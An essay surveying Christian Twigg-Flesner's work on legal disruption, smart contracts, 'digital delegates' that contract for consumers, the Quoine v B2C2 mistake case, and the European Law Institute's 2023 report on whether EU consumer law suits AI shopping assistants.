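# Christian Twigg-Flesner on automated contracting, smart contracts and contract law

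## Does new technology require new contract law? His approach from 2016

Christian Twigg-Flesner is a legal scholar who holds a chair in contract and consumer law at the University of Warwick. He studies how both fields are affected when software takes over some of the steps in making and carrying out a contract. His Warwick profile, *Christian Twigg-Flesner*, lists the automation of transactions and "legal disruption" among his current research topics. He has also served as a reporter, one of the scholars who lead the drafting, for a European Law Institute project on the same subject. The institute is an independent organisation that proposes improvements to European law.

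Since 2016, Twigg-Flesner has broadly held that new technology sometimes requires new contract law, but that nobody can tell whether it does without first examining the existing rules to work out which one fails, and how.

### What the law already requires

A contract in English law begins with an agreement, which lawyers usually divide into an offer by one party and an acceptance by the other. Each side must also provide consideration, which means giving or promising something in return for what it gets, so a mere promise of a gift is not normally binding. The parties must also intend to create legal relations, which is why a dinner guest who fails to turn up cannot be sued. *Smart legal contracts under English law*, a guide by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, adds that the terms must be certain and complete, and that the parties must comply with any required formalities, such as putting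 the contract in writing.

Courts judge agreement objectively, by what a reasonable person in the other party's position would have understood from the words and conduct. A party's private reservations don't matter. Someone who signs a document without reading it is normally bound by it.

Mistake can make a contract void, as though it had never existed, but only in limited circumstances, and simply paying too much is not one of them. Both parties must share a fundamental false assumption, such as that the cargo they are trading still exists, or one party must be wrong about the terms and the other must know it. For example, there may be no contract if a buyer orders a £1,000 laptop that a shop has obviously mispriced at £10.

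English law imposes no general duty on a seller to volunteer information to another business. But a trader dealing with a consumer must state certain facts before the contract is made, including the product's main features and total price. These pre-contractual information duties exist because legislators presume that the consumer knows less than the trader and has less bargaining power. The European Law Institute's *EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2023), an interim report on whether EU law is ready for automated decision-making, says the presumption holds whatever the individual consumer knows. A contract lawyer buying a toaster online gets the same protection as everyone else. In *Digital Assistants and Consumer Law* (2025), Twigg-Flesner asks whether that presumption should at least be open to re-examination once consumers have capable software working for them.

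### Smart contracts, and two kinds of automation

A smart contract is a self-executing program, usually built from if-then rules, that carries out a transaction. Many run on a blockchain, a shared ledger with identical copies on many computers. The name is misleading, because a smart contract is not necessarily a contract in law. On its page *Smart contracts*, the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, gives online gambling programs and the exchange of digital collectibles as examples of their use. It uses the term "smart legal contract" only for a program that defines or performs the obligations of a legally binding contract.

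Insurance that pays out automatically is a standard example, and the law firm Burges Salmon includes it in a list of uses. Suppose a traveller buys flight-delay insurance on an insurer's website. A program monitors the airport's data and, if the plane lands more than three hours late, sends her £200 without requiring a claim form. She chose the policy and agreed to its terms in the ordinary way, and software took over only the performance. Now suppose her own software buys such a policy whenever it finds a flight in her calendar, and the insurer's software sets the price and confirms the sale. Software has then taken over the formation of the contract too, and it is much less obvious who made the offer, who accepted it, and what either of them intended.

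Another law firm, Clifford Chance, raised this difficulty in *Legal considerations around smart contracts* (2021). A business can automate its offers, as shopping websites do, but the firm reads English law as requiring an act of human will for a valid acceptance. Two programs exchanging messages might therefore produce only cross-offers, which do not form an agreement.

The argument seems to prove less than it is meant to. Courts infer a person's will from conduct, and switching on a program that will accept offers on certain conditions is conduct. The leading case is *Quoine v B2C2* (Singapore, 2020), which Castle (2022) uses in *Smart contracts* to illustrate automated contracting under the common law. It concerned seven fully automated trades. *Contract Law and Technological Disruption* (2025), an extended critique of the case, argues that the central point is that one or both parties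 had decided to rely on technological assistance. That decision involves human will, even if it is some way removed from the individual trade.

In November 2021 the Law Commission advised the government that existing law could support smart legal contracts without a new statute. It expected judges to develop the common law step by step in particular contexts, and it identified only two areas for further work: deeds, and the rules on which country's law applies to a dispute and which country's courts hear it.

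### The 2016 chapter

Twigg-Flesner had warned against rushing to legislate five years earlier. His chapter *Disruptive Technology – Disrupted Law?* appeared in De Franceschi's *European Contract Law and the Digital Single Market* (2016), a collection that grew out of seminars at the University of Ferrara that spring. When he wrote, the European Commission had recently proposed directives on digital content and online sales, and several of the other contributors wrote about them.

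Twigg-Flesner took his central idea from Clayton Christensen, the business scholar who wrote *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997). Christensen distinguished sustaining technology, which gradually improves a product that established firms already sell, from disruptive technology, which is new and often less reliable at first but improves quickly. His best-known example was disk drives. Established firms made large drives for mainframe computers, and their customers saw no use for smaller drives with less capacity. Other firms sold the small drives to makers of smaller computers, improved them, and eventually took the mainframe customers too.

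The chapter looked beyond smart contracts, or any other single device, to the digitalisation of many activities at once through the internet and connected products. Twigg-Flesner called this a "disruptive development" and thought it posed challenges for contract law, particularly for "established paradigms forming the basis of many legal rules". He concluded that lawmakers should first establish which specific problems the digital revolution creates for businesses and for consumers, and then address those problems, because a hasty response could cause more problems than it solves.

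His later work makes the challenge to those paradigms more concrete. In 2020 he wrote that digital technology brings both new ways of doing things, such as concluding a sale, and new objects for the law to deal with, such as digitally stored information. A law of sale that developed around tangible goods is hard to apply to a downloaded film, but that does not make the whole law of sale out of date. He later summarised his chapter in *Legal Disruption and Times of Crisis* (2020) as arguing that some familiar principles and doctrines might have to change, but that such changes would not necessarily "disrupt" contract law in any properly defined sense.

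### When a reform disrupts the law

Christensen's theory of disruption is about firms losing customers, which law doesn't have. Twigg-Flesner worked out a definition of legal disruption in June 2020, during the first months of the pandemic, in *The potential of the Covid-19 Crisis to cause legal disruption to Contracts* (2021). Although the pandemic prompted the paper, he meant the concept to cover technology too.

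Lawmakers can fill a gap in the existing rules by extending a familiar rule. The EU and the United Kingdom did this when they required digital content, such as downloads and apps, to conform to the contract, as goods already had to. The legal scholar Roger Brownsword calls this preference for continuity "coherentism". On Twigg-Flesner's account, merely adding provisions like these is not disruptive.

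Lawmakers can also write a rule for one problem without much regard for how it fits with the rest of the law, an approach Brownsword calls "regulatory instrumentalism". The pandemic moratoria on loan and rent payments were of this type. The special rule then governs its target, while the old law governs everything else. Twigg-Flesner counts this as a first, limited level of disruption. True legal disruption comes only when the special rule starts to apply outside its target and displaces the old law there. This closely parallels the case of disk drives, where a separate market for small drives did the established firms no harm until their own customers moved into it.

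The spread can happen openly, through legislation, or quietly, as when judges reinterpret old doctrines in light of a principle behind the special rule. Twigg-Flesner takes his example of a principle that might spread this way from Iain Ramsay, who suggested that the moratoria, together with older rules on rescheduling consumer debts, could point to an emerging idea of "social force majeure".

He built a four-step procedure around this concept: test the existing law, add targeted rules where it falls short, unwind whatever was meant to be temporary, and then consider lasting reform. A rule can cover a new situation and still give a poor result, so testing contract law on smart contracts means checking its results as well as whether it applies. For example, the English doctrine of frustration, which deals with events that make performance impossible or radically different, ends the contract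 automatically, even though neither party may want that.

The pandemic is an awkward model for technology in one respect. Emergency rules expire, whereas Twigg-Flesner accepts that the changes technology prompts tend to last, and that the unwinding step would not normally arise for them. For example, a rule that let consumers cancel, within an hour, any purchase their software had made would not lapse with time. Only the drafting of its scope would stop it from spreading to people who shop on their phones, and then to everyone.

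Twigg-Flesner describes his conception of legal disruption as "essentially value-neutral" and expects some disruption to be an improvement. The conception's practical use is to calm the fear that any rule which breaks with the coherence of the law will damage the whole. He argues that coherence is not a sufficient reason to reject a targeted rule if it deals better with a new development, and gives special liability rules for digital technology as a possible example. This is a fair reply to lawyers who resist every exception. It leaves open the large question of whether a reform was worth making, because a value-neutral concept only helps a legislator see what the reform has done to the surrounding law.

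### A method, with Geraint Howells

Geraint Howells, a consumer lawyer who had already written a book with Twigg-Flesner, was more willing to say what the law should protect. His *Impact of Digitalization on Consumers* cited the 2016 chapter for the point that innovation need not disrupt the consumer protection regime. He also warned that lawyers may play up the effect of technology to win clients, and that academics may do so to win attention: "Nobody gets famous by saying things are not going to change much." He recalled the consultancy hours and papers devoted to the millennium bug, which caused almost no disturbance when midnight came.

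The millennium bug is a weaker example than it looks, because the repairs may be the reason so little went wrong. Howells partly concedes this when he adds that there was good reason to prepare. His stronger argument is that technology changes quickly, so a rule written for one version of it is soon out of date. Contract law rebuilt around the blockchain would be of little use if something else replaced the blockchain. He therefore wanted a high threshold for giving up existing protection. He counted himself among the coherentists, but allowed that online platforms might need a new type of rule.

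The two men combined these positions in Twigg-Flesner and Howells's *Adapting Consumer Law to New Technologies* (2025). In the abstract of the September 2024 draft they describe their central thesis as the need for a methodical approach, with several steps and with room for different responses to different technologies. Lawmakers should begin by identifying the precise challenge that a technology poses, since many new applications will need no legal change at all. Where change is needed, they should test three responses:

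- adjust the existing rules;
- create analogous rules suited to the digital setting;
- regulate in a new way, for instance by setting requirements for the technology itself instead of giving consumers more rights.

The aim is to find the best mix of responses, so a legislator need not choose only one. Adjustment and analogy are the coherentist options from the 2020 paper, and new models of regulation allow for the instrumentalist one. The 2025 chapter adds to the earlier concept an overriding condition that reform must not dilute consumer protection. This condition means the method can rule out a reform, which a neutral account of disruption could not do.

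The method still leaves much to judgment, because people can disagree about whether a given reform dilutes protection, especially one that replaces a right with a technical safeguard. Twigg-Flesner and Howells apply it to the EU's reform of product liability and to digital assistants that conclude contracts for consumers. Twigg-Flesner had already tended towards technical requirements when writing alone about what he calls "digital delegates", in *Consumers, Digital Delegates, Contract Formation and Consumer Law* (2023).

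### From smart contracts to AI

In November 2023 he gave a seminar at the University of Reading. In its abstract, *Algorithmic Contracts* (2023), he wrote that after much excitement about smart contracts, the focus had shifted to automation through AI, especially deep-learning algorithms. His slides, *Algorithmic Contracts and Consumer Law* (2023), set AI decision-making alongside the whole life of a contract, from negotiation and formation to performance and remedies for breach, whereas delay insurance that pays out automatically involves only part of it.

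The European Law Institute's Interim Report, which followed in December, also gives smart contracts little space. The project team, whose reporters included Twigg-Flesner, set aside direct debits, subscriptions and automatic renewals because it considered them familiar arrangements that existing rules handle well enough. It dealt with smart contracts in a footnote, as one tool for facilitating transactions. The report defines an algorithmic contract as one that a party negotiates, concludes or performs through a digital assistant. This includes performance through a smart contract, whether or not it uses a blockchain.

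In the same footnote they describe smart contracts as "akin to deterministic algorithms", which follow a set number of steps and always give the same output for the same input. The delay-insurance program fits this description because it always pays the same sum for the same landing time. If the sum is wrong, someone can look for the faulty line of code or the bad data. A system that has learned from data how to choose among hundreds of insurers is harder to check in this way, and the project team thought it conceivable that such a system might one day make a decision outside the range its creators had anticipated.

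## Who is bound when software makes the contract? The digital delegate, 2023 to 2024

If a system that has learned from data buys something nobody expected, someone has to pay for it or send it back. Twigg-Flesner worked on that problem before the Interim Report came out, in a chapter he drafted in June 2023. The chapter, *Consumers and Digital Delegates*, appeared in October 2024 in DiMatteo, Poncibó and Howells's *The Cambridge Handbook of AI and Consumer Law*.

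Twigg-Flesner uses "digital delegate" for an AI application that takes over some or all of a consumer's contracting. It might decide when to buy something and on what terms, complete the purchase, and deal with later problems such as late delivery. The chapter concentrates on contract formation. He called the analysis speculative because it rested on assumptions about what such applications would be able to do. Part of the speculation came true in January 2025, when OpenAI released a preview of Operator, an agent that could buy goods and book train tickets on ordinary websites.

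### A purchase nobody decided to make

Suppose a woman tells her digital delegate to keep the house stocked with cat food for no more than £40 a month. At three one morning, while she is asleep, it finds a good price at a shop she has never heard of, orders two dozen tins and pays. In an ordinary online sale, the customer's order is usually the offer and the shop's confirmation is the acceptance. Both messages are sent here, but neither the woman nor anyone at the shop knows that a contract is being made.

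The European Law Institute's project team pointed out in the Interim Report that many websites already process orders automatically, and that no one now questions the resulting contracts. But a shop fixes its prices and terms before its website goes live, so it has agreed in general to every sale that follows. The cat owner has not chosen the shop, the brand, the terms or the time of purchase. Herbosch (2023), in *Contracting with Artificial Intelligence*, sees a conflict here because a system may enter contracts that its user did not foresee, while contract law requires an intention to be bound.

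The objective test of agreement works only if the order counts as her conduct, which has to be settled first. The test seems to solve the problem because the order looks to the shop exactly like one she typed herself.

### Why the contract binds the consumer

Twigg-Flesner argues for attribution, meaning that the law should treat what the digital delegate does as done by the consumer who deployed it. In the slides for his November 2023 seminar, he presented this as the first principle of the Institute's project, on the condition that design requirements "mitigate" attribution so that the consumer keeps ultimate control. The project team likewise thought that this control justified holding consumers to their software's decisions.

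Attribution also benefits the consumer. If the cat owner is the buyer, she has a contract with a trader and keeps all her consumer rights against the shop. Without a buyer, she would have no contract to enforce if the tins arrived dented. Attribution also helps the shop, which cannot see what instructions she gave and needs to know that somebody will pay.

Other scholars reach a similar result through the law of agency, which governs people who make contracts for others. Lauren Scholz's *Algorithmic Contracts* (2017) starts from high-speed trading, where programs set prices in milliseconds. Scholz argues that American contract law treats every algorithm as a tool that carries out its owner's will. That is accurate for a calculator but doubtful for a "black box" system, whose choices its owner can't predict and sometimes can't understand afterwards. Scholz concludes that contracts made by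 such systems are probably unenforceable under existing doctrine, and proposes treating the algorithm as a "constructive agent", so that a company authorises its contracts in advance or ratifies them later. Samir Chopra and Laurence White had proposed an agency analysis in 2009, in *Artificial Agents and the Contracting Problem*.

Agency law has a clear attraction for consumers because an agent's authority has limits. If the delegate spends £900 on a cat tree, its owner can say that she authorised only cat food. She can't say this under the project team's version of attribution, which treats even wholly unanticipated decisions as hers in relation to the trader. In practice the advantage is smaller, because a principal who leads others to believe that an agent has authority must usually honour what the agent agrees, and a shop would argue that she did this by giving the delegate her name and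 payment card. Agency law also normally gives a disappointed trader a claim against an agent who exceeded its authority, but that claim is worthless against software with no assets. The project team kept its attribution rule separate from agency and declined to equate a digital assistant with an "agent" in the legal sense.

Legislation can also settle the point directly. The American contract scholar Hoffman notes that 49 states have adopted section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which electronic agents can form a contract by interacting with each other. According to the official comment, the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machines. Scholz objects that the Act could validate any supposed contract merely because it is electronic, which would leave companies little reason to understand the algorithms they deploy. That objection applies more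 strongly to a trading firm than to the cat owner, who could not inspect her delegate's workings even if she had a strong incentive to do so.

Eliza Mik, a contract lawyer in Hong Kong, thinks most of this debate is unnecessary. Her 2020 article, *From Automation to Autonomy*, is subtitled "Some Non-existent Problems in Contract Law". In *Much ado about artificial intelligence* (2022), she wrote that existing principles easily accommodate automated contracting. In *Artificial intention, unintended contracts* (2025), she complained that every couple of years legal scholars revive the theory that contracts formed by programs are "unintended" and invalid because programs have no mental states. Zhai, in *Autonomous systems*, also finds no need for a special regime, even for unexpected outputs.

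Mik seems right about validity, because contract law has never required a buyer to have in mind each purchase her software makes. Twigg-Flesner reaches almost the same conclusion about who is bound, but they differ over what remains to be done. A contract can be valid even though the consumer would have stopped it if she had heard about it in time, and most of his chapter's discussion of formation concerns how she might do so.

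### When the consumer can intervene

The chapter discusses the opportunities roughly in the order they would arise. Before deploying the delegate, the consumer can decide what to hand over to it. The cat owner might limit hers to pet food, name three acceptable shops and cap each order at £20. This control takes the least effort, because she has to set it only once, but it depends on her guessing in advance what could go wrong.

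After deployment, the buyer may be able to intervene in a purchase before it becomes binding. The delegate can ask for her approval and buy only if she gives it, or it can notify her of the purchase and go ahead unless she objects within a short time. The project team preferred the second design because asking permission each time would leave little of the process automated. English law does not normally let a seller treat a buyer's silence as acceptance, but here the buyer is silent towards her own software, which then sends the seller an express order.

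An opportunity to object helps consumers only if they notice it. A ten-minute window at three in the morning gives a sleeping person no control, and someone who gets fifteen notices a day will soon stop reading them. The delegate could hold night-time orders until breakfast, or send notices only for unusual purchases. The first option slows purchases and the second reduces protection, and the right balance is probably different for cat food than for a flight whose price is about to rise.

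The consumer can change the delegate's parameters at any time, for instance by lowering the monthly budget when she loses her job. She can also suspend or deactivate it, for instance when the cat dies. These changes affect only future purchases, so an order the shop has already confirmed stays in place.

Finally, she may want to end a contract after it is made. Consumers in the EU and the United Kingdom can already withdraw from most online purchases within fourteen days without giving a reason. The exceptions include food that spoils quickly, made-to-measure goods and hotel rooms for fixed dates. The project team considered an extra "grace period" for contracts made by software but decided against it because it would often duplicate the existing right, and thought it better to review the exceptions. Speed is a further difficulty. Clifford Chance observed that contracts between two programs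 usually execute immediately, so the money and goods may already have changed hands by the time anyone challenges the contract.

### If the consumer never had the chance

A supplier might sell a delegate that gives the consumer no opportunity to object. The chapter discusses this case separately, just before termination after the contract is concluded, which suggests that a later way out matters most when the consumer had no earlier one. The logic of attribution supports this too, because if control justifies binding the consumer, then a consumer without control has a good argument that the contract should not bind her, or at least not permanently.

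The shop did nothing wrong. It received an ordinary order and usually cannot know whether the buyer's software warned her. Releasing her from the contract makes the shop pay for a defect in somebody else's product, while holding her to it leaves her with the loss unless she can recover it from the delegate's supplier, who could have prevented it. Letting her end the contract while the goods can still be returned undamaged is a sensible compromise for tins of cat food, but it does little to help a buyer whose software booked a non-refundable hotel room for a night that has passed.

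### Technical features or new rights?

Twigg-Flesner's main conclusion is that consumers need controls over their delegates, and that lawmakers might best provide them by requiring certain technical features rather than by creating new consumer rights. In the abstract of the same chapter, he warns against assuming that regulation should focus on the technology itself, which seems to conflict slightly with his list of required features. The two positions are compatible if the requirements apply to a particular use of the technology. Lawmakers would then require a stop button in a program that buys things for consumers, but not in a chess program built on the same AI model.

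The practical case for features is strong. To use a right, a consumer must know about it, notice that something has gone wrong, and write to a trader who may refuse. A spending cap works automatically. A required feature also puts the burden on the developer, who can build it once for every user, whereas a new right of cancellation would burden every shop that received an automated order.

But a requirement does not settle what a court should do when the developer ignores it. If the cat owner's delegate has no stop button, she still has a bill from the shop, and a fine on the developer won't pay it. She needs a legal consequence that she can invoke herself, which amounts to a right. Developers can also comply in form only, by hiding the button deep in the menus. And a rule that specifies features too closely will become outdated, as Howells feared.

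The Interim Report also concluded that design requirements would be more effective than new consumer law rules, but this is weak corroboration because Twigg-Flesner was one of its reporters. The project team also acknowledged that it had no robust market data on how firms might develop digital assistants or whether consumers would want them, so the case for features rests on reasoning about how people would behave. The conclusion is convincing as a way of preventing unwanted contracts. But features can't replace rights once an unwanted contract exists, and the chapter's discussion of termination seems to reflect this.

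### Mistake and the ten-bitcoin price

Attribution determines whose contract it is, but the contract can still be invalid if one party was mistaken and the other knew. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to apply this rule on mistake, which Singapore shares with England, to trades that no human knew about when they happened.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 a fault cut off the program that supplied most of the exchange's prices, leaving almost no offers available. Quoine's software then calculated that some customers who had traded with borrowed money no longer had enough security. It closed their positions by buying ether, a cryptocurrency, at the best price on offer. That offer came from B2C2, whose trading program used a preset price of ten bitcoin per ether when it lacked market data. The customers therefore paid roughly 250 times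 the going rate of about 0.04 bitcoin. In seven trades B2C2 received some 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the customers had believed they were trading close to the market price, and that B2C2 could not take advantage of their error. But neither program believed or knew anything. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that a majority of four judges found for B2C2. They looked for knowledge in the programmer, because both programs were deterministic and did only what their programmers had told them to. According to Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal Allows Claims Against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020), the court asks whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer,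 and if so, whether the programmer meant to exploit that.

Maxime Boonen, B2C2's owner, wrote its program in June 2016. According to Quimbee's *B2C2 Ltd. v. Quoine Pte. Ltd*, he included the extreme "deep prices" to protect the company in uncertain markets. He did not include them to exploit a failure at Quoine, which came ten months later. The trial judge considered his state of mind only when he wrote the software. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* explains that the majority extended the period up to the formation of each contract, so a programmer who discovers the problem and leaves the program running cannot rely on earlier innocence. Boonen did not discover the problem before the trades took place.

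Lord Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented and would have allowed the reversal. He asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and considered it obvious that such a trader would have recognised a fundamental error at once. Under the majority's approach, a seller who uses a program keeps the money from a sale at 250 times the market price because he did not realise that anything was wrong, whereas the law could hold a human seller's knowledge of the error against him. Lord Mance's approach avoids this awkward result but reduces certainty, since a trader could not rely on a completed trade until someone had considered how it would look to a reasonable observer.

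### When the system has learned

The majority's test works because someone could trace the ten-bitcoin price to a line of code and ask Boonen why he had written it. A system that learns from data may contain no such line. If the cat owner's delegate has learned that misplaced decimal points save money, it may buy a £300 cat tree for £3 even though nobody told it to look for errors. Its developers made no decision about cat trees, and the owner asked only for cat food. The shop therefore loses under the majority's test, because no programmer had the relevant knowledge. Lord Mance's question can still be answered, because any reasonable buyer would have seen that the price was wrong.

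A consumer's delegate also usually comes from a third party. Boonen owned B2C2, the company that made the trades, so it was natural to treat his knowledge as the company's, but it would be strange to attribute to a consumer what an engineer she has never met knew or should have known. Practising lawyers have noticed the wider problem of attribution. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* accepts that intention can be attributed fairly easily to someone who uses a deterministic program, but questions whether the same reasoning extends to autonomous AI. Browne Jacobson's *The impact of agentic AI on English contract law* notes that the Law Commission recognised this difference in 2021.

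Neither judicial approach helps a consumer much when her own delegate goes wrong. Suppose it orders 400 tins at the normal price. The shop may assume that she runs a cattery. Because it neither knows of an error nor has reason to suspect one, an English court would probably hold her to the order. It is unclear whether she has even made a mistake, since she did not know about the purchase and so believed nothing false about it.

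Twigg-Flesner raised this difficulty in his November 2023 seminar, on a slide about unexpected decisions. He asked whether the situation was "akin to 'mistake'" and noted that this was a matter for national law. He listed contract conclusion and unexpected decisions as the "big question" for the next stage of the project. The Interim Report, published the following month, took no position on mistake either. The project team accepted that national law might invalidate some of these contracts, but in principle did not intend the rules to distinguish between consumers who use software and those who don't.

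The outcome therefore depends on where the consumer lives. German law lets a person rescind a declaration she did not mean to make if she compensates the other side for relying on it. Lawyers could dispute whether a delegate's order qualifies. English law gives her no comparable right when the shop had no reason to notice the error.

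## Is EU consumer law ready? The 2023 report

The European Law Institute's project team could leave the rules on mistake to national law because its first task was narrower. The team asked whether the EU's consumer directives, which each member state must write into its own law, would still work if many people bought things through digital assistants. The Institute uses this term for software that takes over steps in contracting for its user.

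The European Law Institute's *Council Decision CD 2023/20* (2023) made the Interim Report an official statement of the Institute, so its positions are those of the Institute and the whole team, not Twigg-Flesner's alone.

### The test and the verdict

The team counted EU consumer law as ready if people could use digital assistants without losing any of the protection they have now. A ban on assistants would fail this test even though it would preserve every existing right, and a law that let assistants buy freely but took away their owners' right to return the goods would fail too. The test does not cover whether the result would be the best possible law, a question the European Law Institute postponed to the project's second phase.

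The analysis depends on separating two contracts. Someone who downloads a shopping app and uses it to buy running shoes has a digital assistant contract with the app's supplier ("Contract 1" in the Interim Report) and an algorithmic contract with the shoe shop ("Contract 2"). Only the consumer is a party to both. The team excluded assistants that consumers build themselves.

The 2023 report concluded that the directives were almost ready and needed mostly minor adjustments. This conclusion depends on assistants having the design features that justify attribution, such as a way to stop a purchase, but no directive yet required suppliers to include them.

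Eight principles guided the proposed changes:

1. The law attributes a digital assistant's actions to the consumer who deployed it, provided that she keeps ultimate control.
2. Consumer law applies to algorithmic contracts as it does to other consumer contracts.
3. Traders' pre-contractual information duties continue to apply.
4. Traders may not block digital assistants, or treat their users differently, without good reason.
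5. Each side discloses that it is using an assistant, preferably through a signal built into the software.
6. The law protects assistants from manipulation, as it already protects people.
7. Consumers can set and revise the assistant's parameters, and suppliers disclose any that they have fixed in advance.
8. Suppliers disclose conflicts of interest, for instance when an assistant considers only the shops on its supplier's own platform.

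The second principle follows from the first. The third needs more defence, because capable software seems to remove the reason for the duty.

### Why the shop must still inform a buyer who has software

EU law makes traders disclose facts on the theory that informed consumers choose rationally. The team acknowledged that behavioural research had already weakened that theory, because people often ignore what traders tell them. Digital assistants also challenge this approach, because if an assistant can compare forty shops and check each one's claims in a few seconds, it is not obvious why every shop should still prepare information for a consumer who will never look at it.

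The team answered that the duty has never depended on what a particular buyer knows. Horațiu Costea, a Romanian commercial lawyer, is a real counterpart to the lawyer with the toaster. He borrowed money from Volksbank in 2008 and later challenged a "risk charge" in the loan agreement as unfair. The Romanian court asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) whether he could be a consumer. In *Costea* (2015), the CJEU confirmed that he could, as long as the loan had nothing to do with his profession. It held that the concept of a consumer is objective and distinct from the knowledge a person actually has.

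The second case concerned whether someone who acquires expertise can still be a consumer. Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, sued Facebook in Vienna under a rule that lets consumers sue in their home courts. By then he had published two books about his legal battles with the company, given paid lectures, and persuaded more than 25,000 people to assign him their claims. The first court dismissed his case because it considered that he also used Facebook professionally. In *Schrems v Facebook* (2018), the CJEU ruled that he remained a consumer despite his expertise and campaigning, but that he could not bring other people's claims in Vienna along with his own.

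The cases support the view that software shouldn't reduce a shopper's protection, since a lawyer's own training doesn't reduce his. But both cases concern who counts as a consumer, not what a trader must tell one. In *Costea* the judges also relied on bargaining power, because a borrower can't rewrite the bank's standard terms however much law he knows. That reasoning fits unfair terms better than information duties, which exist mainly to make up for a lack of knowledge. The judgments therefore show that courts should not withdraw protection from individual buyers just because they are well informed, but not that legislators should keep information duties unchanged if nearly every buyer had excellent software.

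There are also practical reasons to keep the duty to publish information. Traders deal with people who use assistants and people who don't, so the team thought that traders' obligations should be the same for both. It also expected developers to design assistants around the information that the law already makes traders publish. For example, an assistant can easily compare delivery charges if every shop has to state them. Repealing the duty because assistants seem to make it unnecessary could remove some of the data they rely on.

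For algorithmic contracts, the team wanted traders to supply the information in a form machines can read as well as one people can understand. The assistant would use it to make its choice, and the consumer could receive it with notice of an upcoming purchase. Consumers would not have to read it, because the law has only ever required traders to provide it.

The team would treat the consumer as knowing a fact that the assistant found for itself only if she could see it too, for example in a log. Suppose an assistant reads a forum post saying that a kettle leaks, but buys it anyway. If the post never appeared in a log or other record that the consumer could open, the shop could not argue that she knew about the leak.

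### When the assistant makes up for the trader's failure

A well-informed assistant can still affect the consumer's right to compensation. Suppose a shop falsely claims that its sale ends at midnight. A consumer shopping for herself might hurry, miss a better price elsewhere, and then be able to claim the difference as compensation. If her assistant instead compares forty shops, finds that this one is the cheapest, and buys from it, the shop has still broken the law, but she has no loss to claim for.

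According to the European Law Institute's analysis, she would probably have no individual claim, because she could not show a loss or that the false statement caused it. A public authority could still penalise the shop, and collective proceedings would still be possible. The team wanted the law to explicitly allow penalties when a trader tries to deceive a consumer and fails only because of her software.

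This is fair in the individual case, since compensation is for people who have lost something, but its wider effect is less welcome. If assistants become good at catching false claims, fewer buyers will have a loss to sue over, and deterrence will depend more on how willing the authorities are to act. Buyers who did lose money could also face a new argument that their software must have detected the false claim. To answer it, they would need a record of what the software had found.

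### What would change the team's mind

The team had a low opinion of the AI of 2023. A year after the release of ChatGPT, it wrote that large language models were "only good at producing output that sounds plausible" and that nobody could rely on them for true and verified information. It mentioned Auto-GPT and AgentGPT, early programs that tried to carry out tasks by themselves, as possible stepping stones towards the assistants it had in mind. An assistant that invented facts could make a worse choice than its owner would have made, and her claim would then be against the assistant's supplier, because the shop had told the truth. The shopping agents now on sale are much more capable than the systems the team was judging.

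The team also said that the information model might need "recalibration" if digital assistants could reliably manage information better than consumers, particularly in gathering and using it. Many consumers read almost nothing before they buy, so an assistant would not have to do much to improve on them. The harder problems are reliability and, as the team pointed out, differences in ability between assistants. A law that relaxed the information duty because the best assistants made it unnecessary would harm people with a cheap assistant or none. The Interim Report does not outline a recalibrated model, although machine-readable information looks like a first step towards one.

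### Redress for a purchase nobody expected

If a consumer is bound to a purchase that nobody anticipated, the team finds the remedy in the consumer's contract with the digital assistant's supplier. An assistant that acts outside its expected limits does not conform to this digital assistant contract, and the supplier is liable for that.

Whether a product conforms depends partly on what the supplier promised and partly on what a consumer can reasonably expect from products of that type. A supplier might therefore argue that surprising decisions are normal for software that learns. The team replied that if such decisions are normal, the supplier should have built in monitoring and emergency brakes. This reply is convincing for spending, because a developer can enforce a cap with a few lines of ordinary code, whatever the learning system recommends.

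A claim for non-conformity is less convincing when the assistant misjudges someone's tastes. In one of the team's examples, a consumer buys presents for friends, and the assistant treats them as evidence of what she likes herself. It then buys her things she doesn't want, and each purchase she fails to stop can distort the profile further. The team thought a claim was plausible but "far from clear-cut", since much would depend on how far she could have corrected the profile.

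The team hoped to prevent most of these disputes by letting the consumer object before the contract binds her. This avoids the overlap that counted against an extra withdrawal period. It also stops an order before the trader has packed anything, so nobody has to pay for a return, as somebody would after a withdrawal. However, a consumer who misses the notice is still bound.

### The coffee machine

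The team repeatedly uses the example of a coffee machine that reorders its own pods. In an invented case of this kind, a man buys a machine for €250 from an electronics shop and sets its digital assistant to spend at most €30 a month. In March it orders €180 of pods from a separate coffee company. The notice reaches his phone during a long flight, and the deadline to object passes before he lands.

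He owes the coffee company €180. The order counts as his, and the company had no way of knowing about the cap. In return it owes him the pods, and he has all the usual rights if they arrive damaged or late.

His best option is the ordinary right of withdrawal. Within fourteen days of delivery he can send back the unopened boxes and recover the price, though he will normally have to pay the return postage. If he is away for three weeks, he loses that right and has to rely on the digital assistant contract.

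The machine did not keep to a limit that it allowed him to set. This is a clear case of non-conformity, but it is less clear whom he should claim against. Under the Consumer Sales Directive, the shop is liable for faulty software in "goods with digital elements", meaning goods that could not perform their functions without it. A coffee machine can make coffee without a purchasing assistant, so it may fall outside this definition. The European Law Institute nevertheless considered that a pre-installed assistant should bring the machine within it, so that the shop would be liable even if another firm had supplied the software under separate terms. If a court disagreed, he would have to claim against the software's supplier under the Digital Content Directive, and he could not return the machine because of the faulty assistant.

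Suppose he wins that argument. The directives entitle him to have the machine repaired or replaced or, failing that, to a lower price or an end to the contract. A repair would prevent another large order in April. Returning the machine would recover his €250 but leave him with €180 of pods and no machine to use them in. He needs damages, which both directives leave to national law. In Germany, for instance, a seller can avoid paying damages by showing that it was not at fault, and a shop that resold a boxed machine with a hidden software defect can usually show this.

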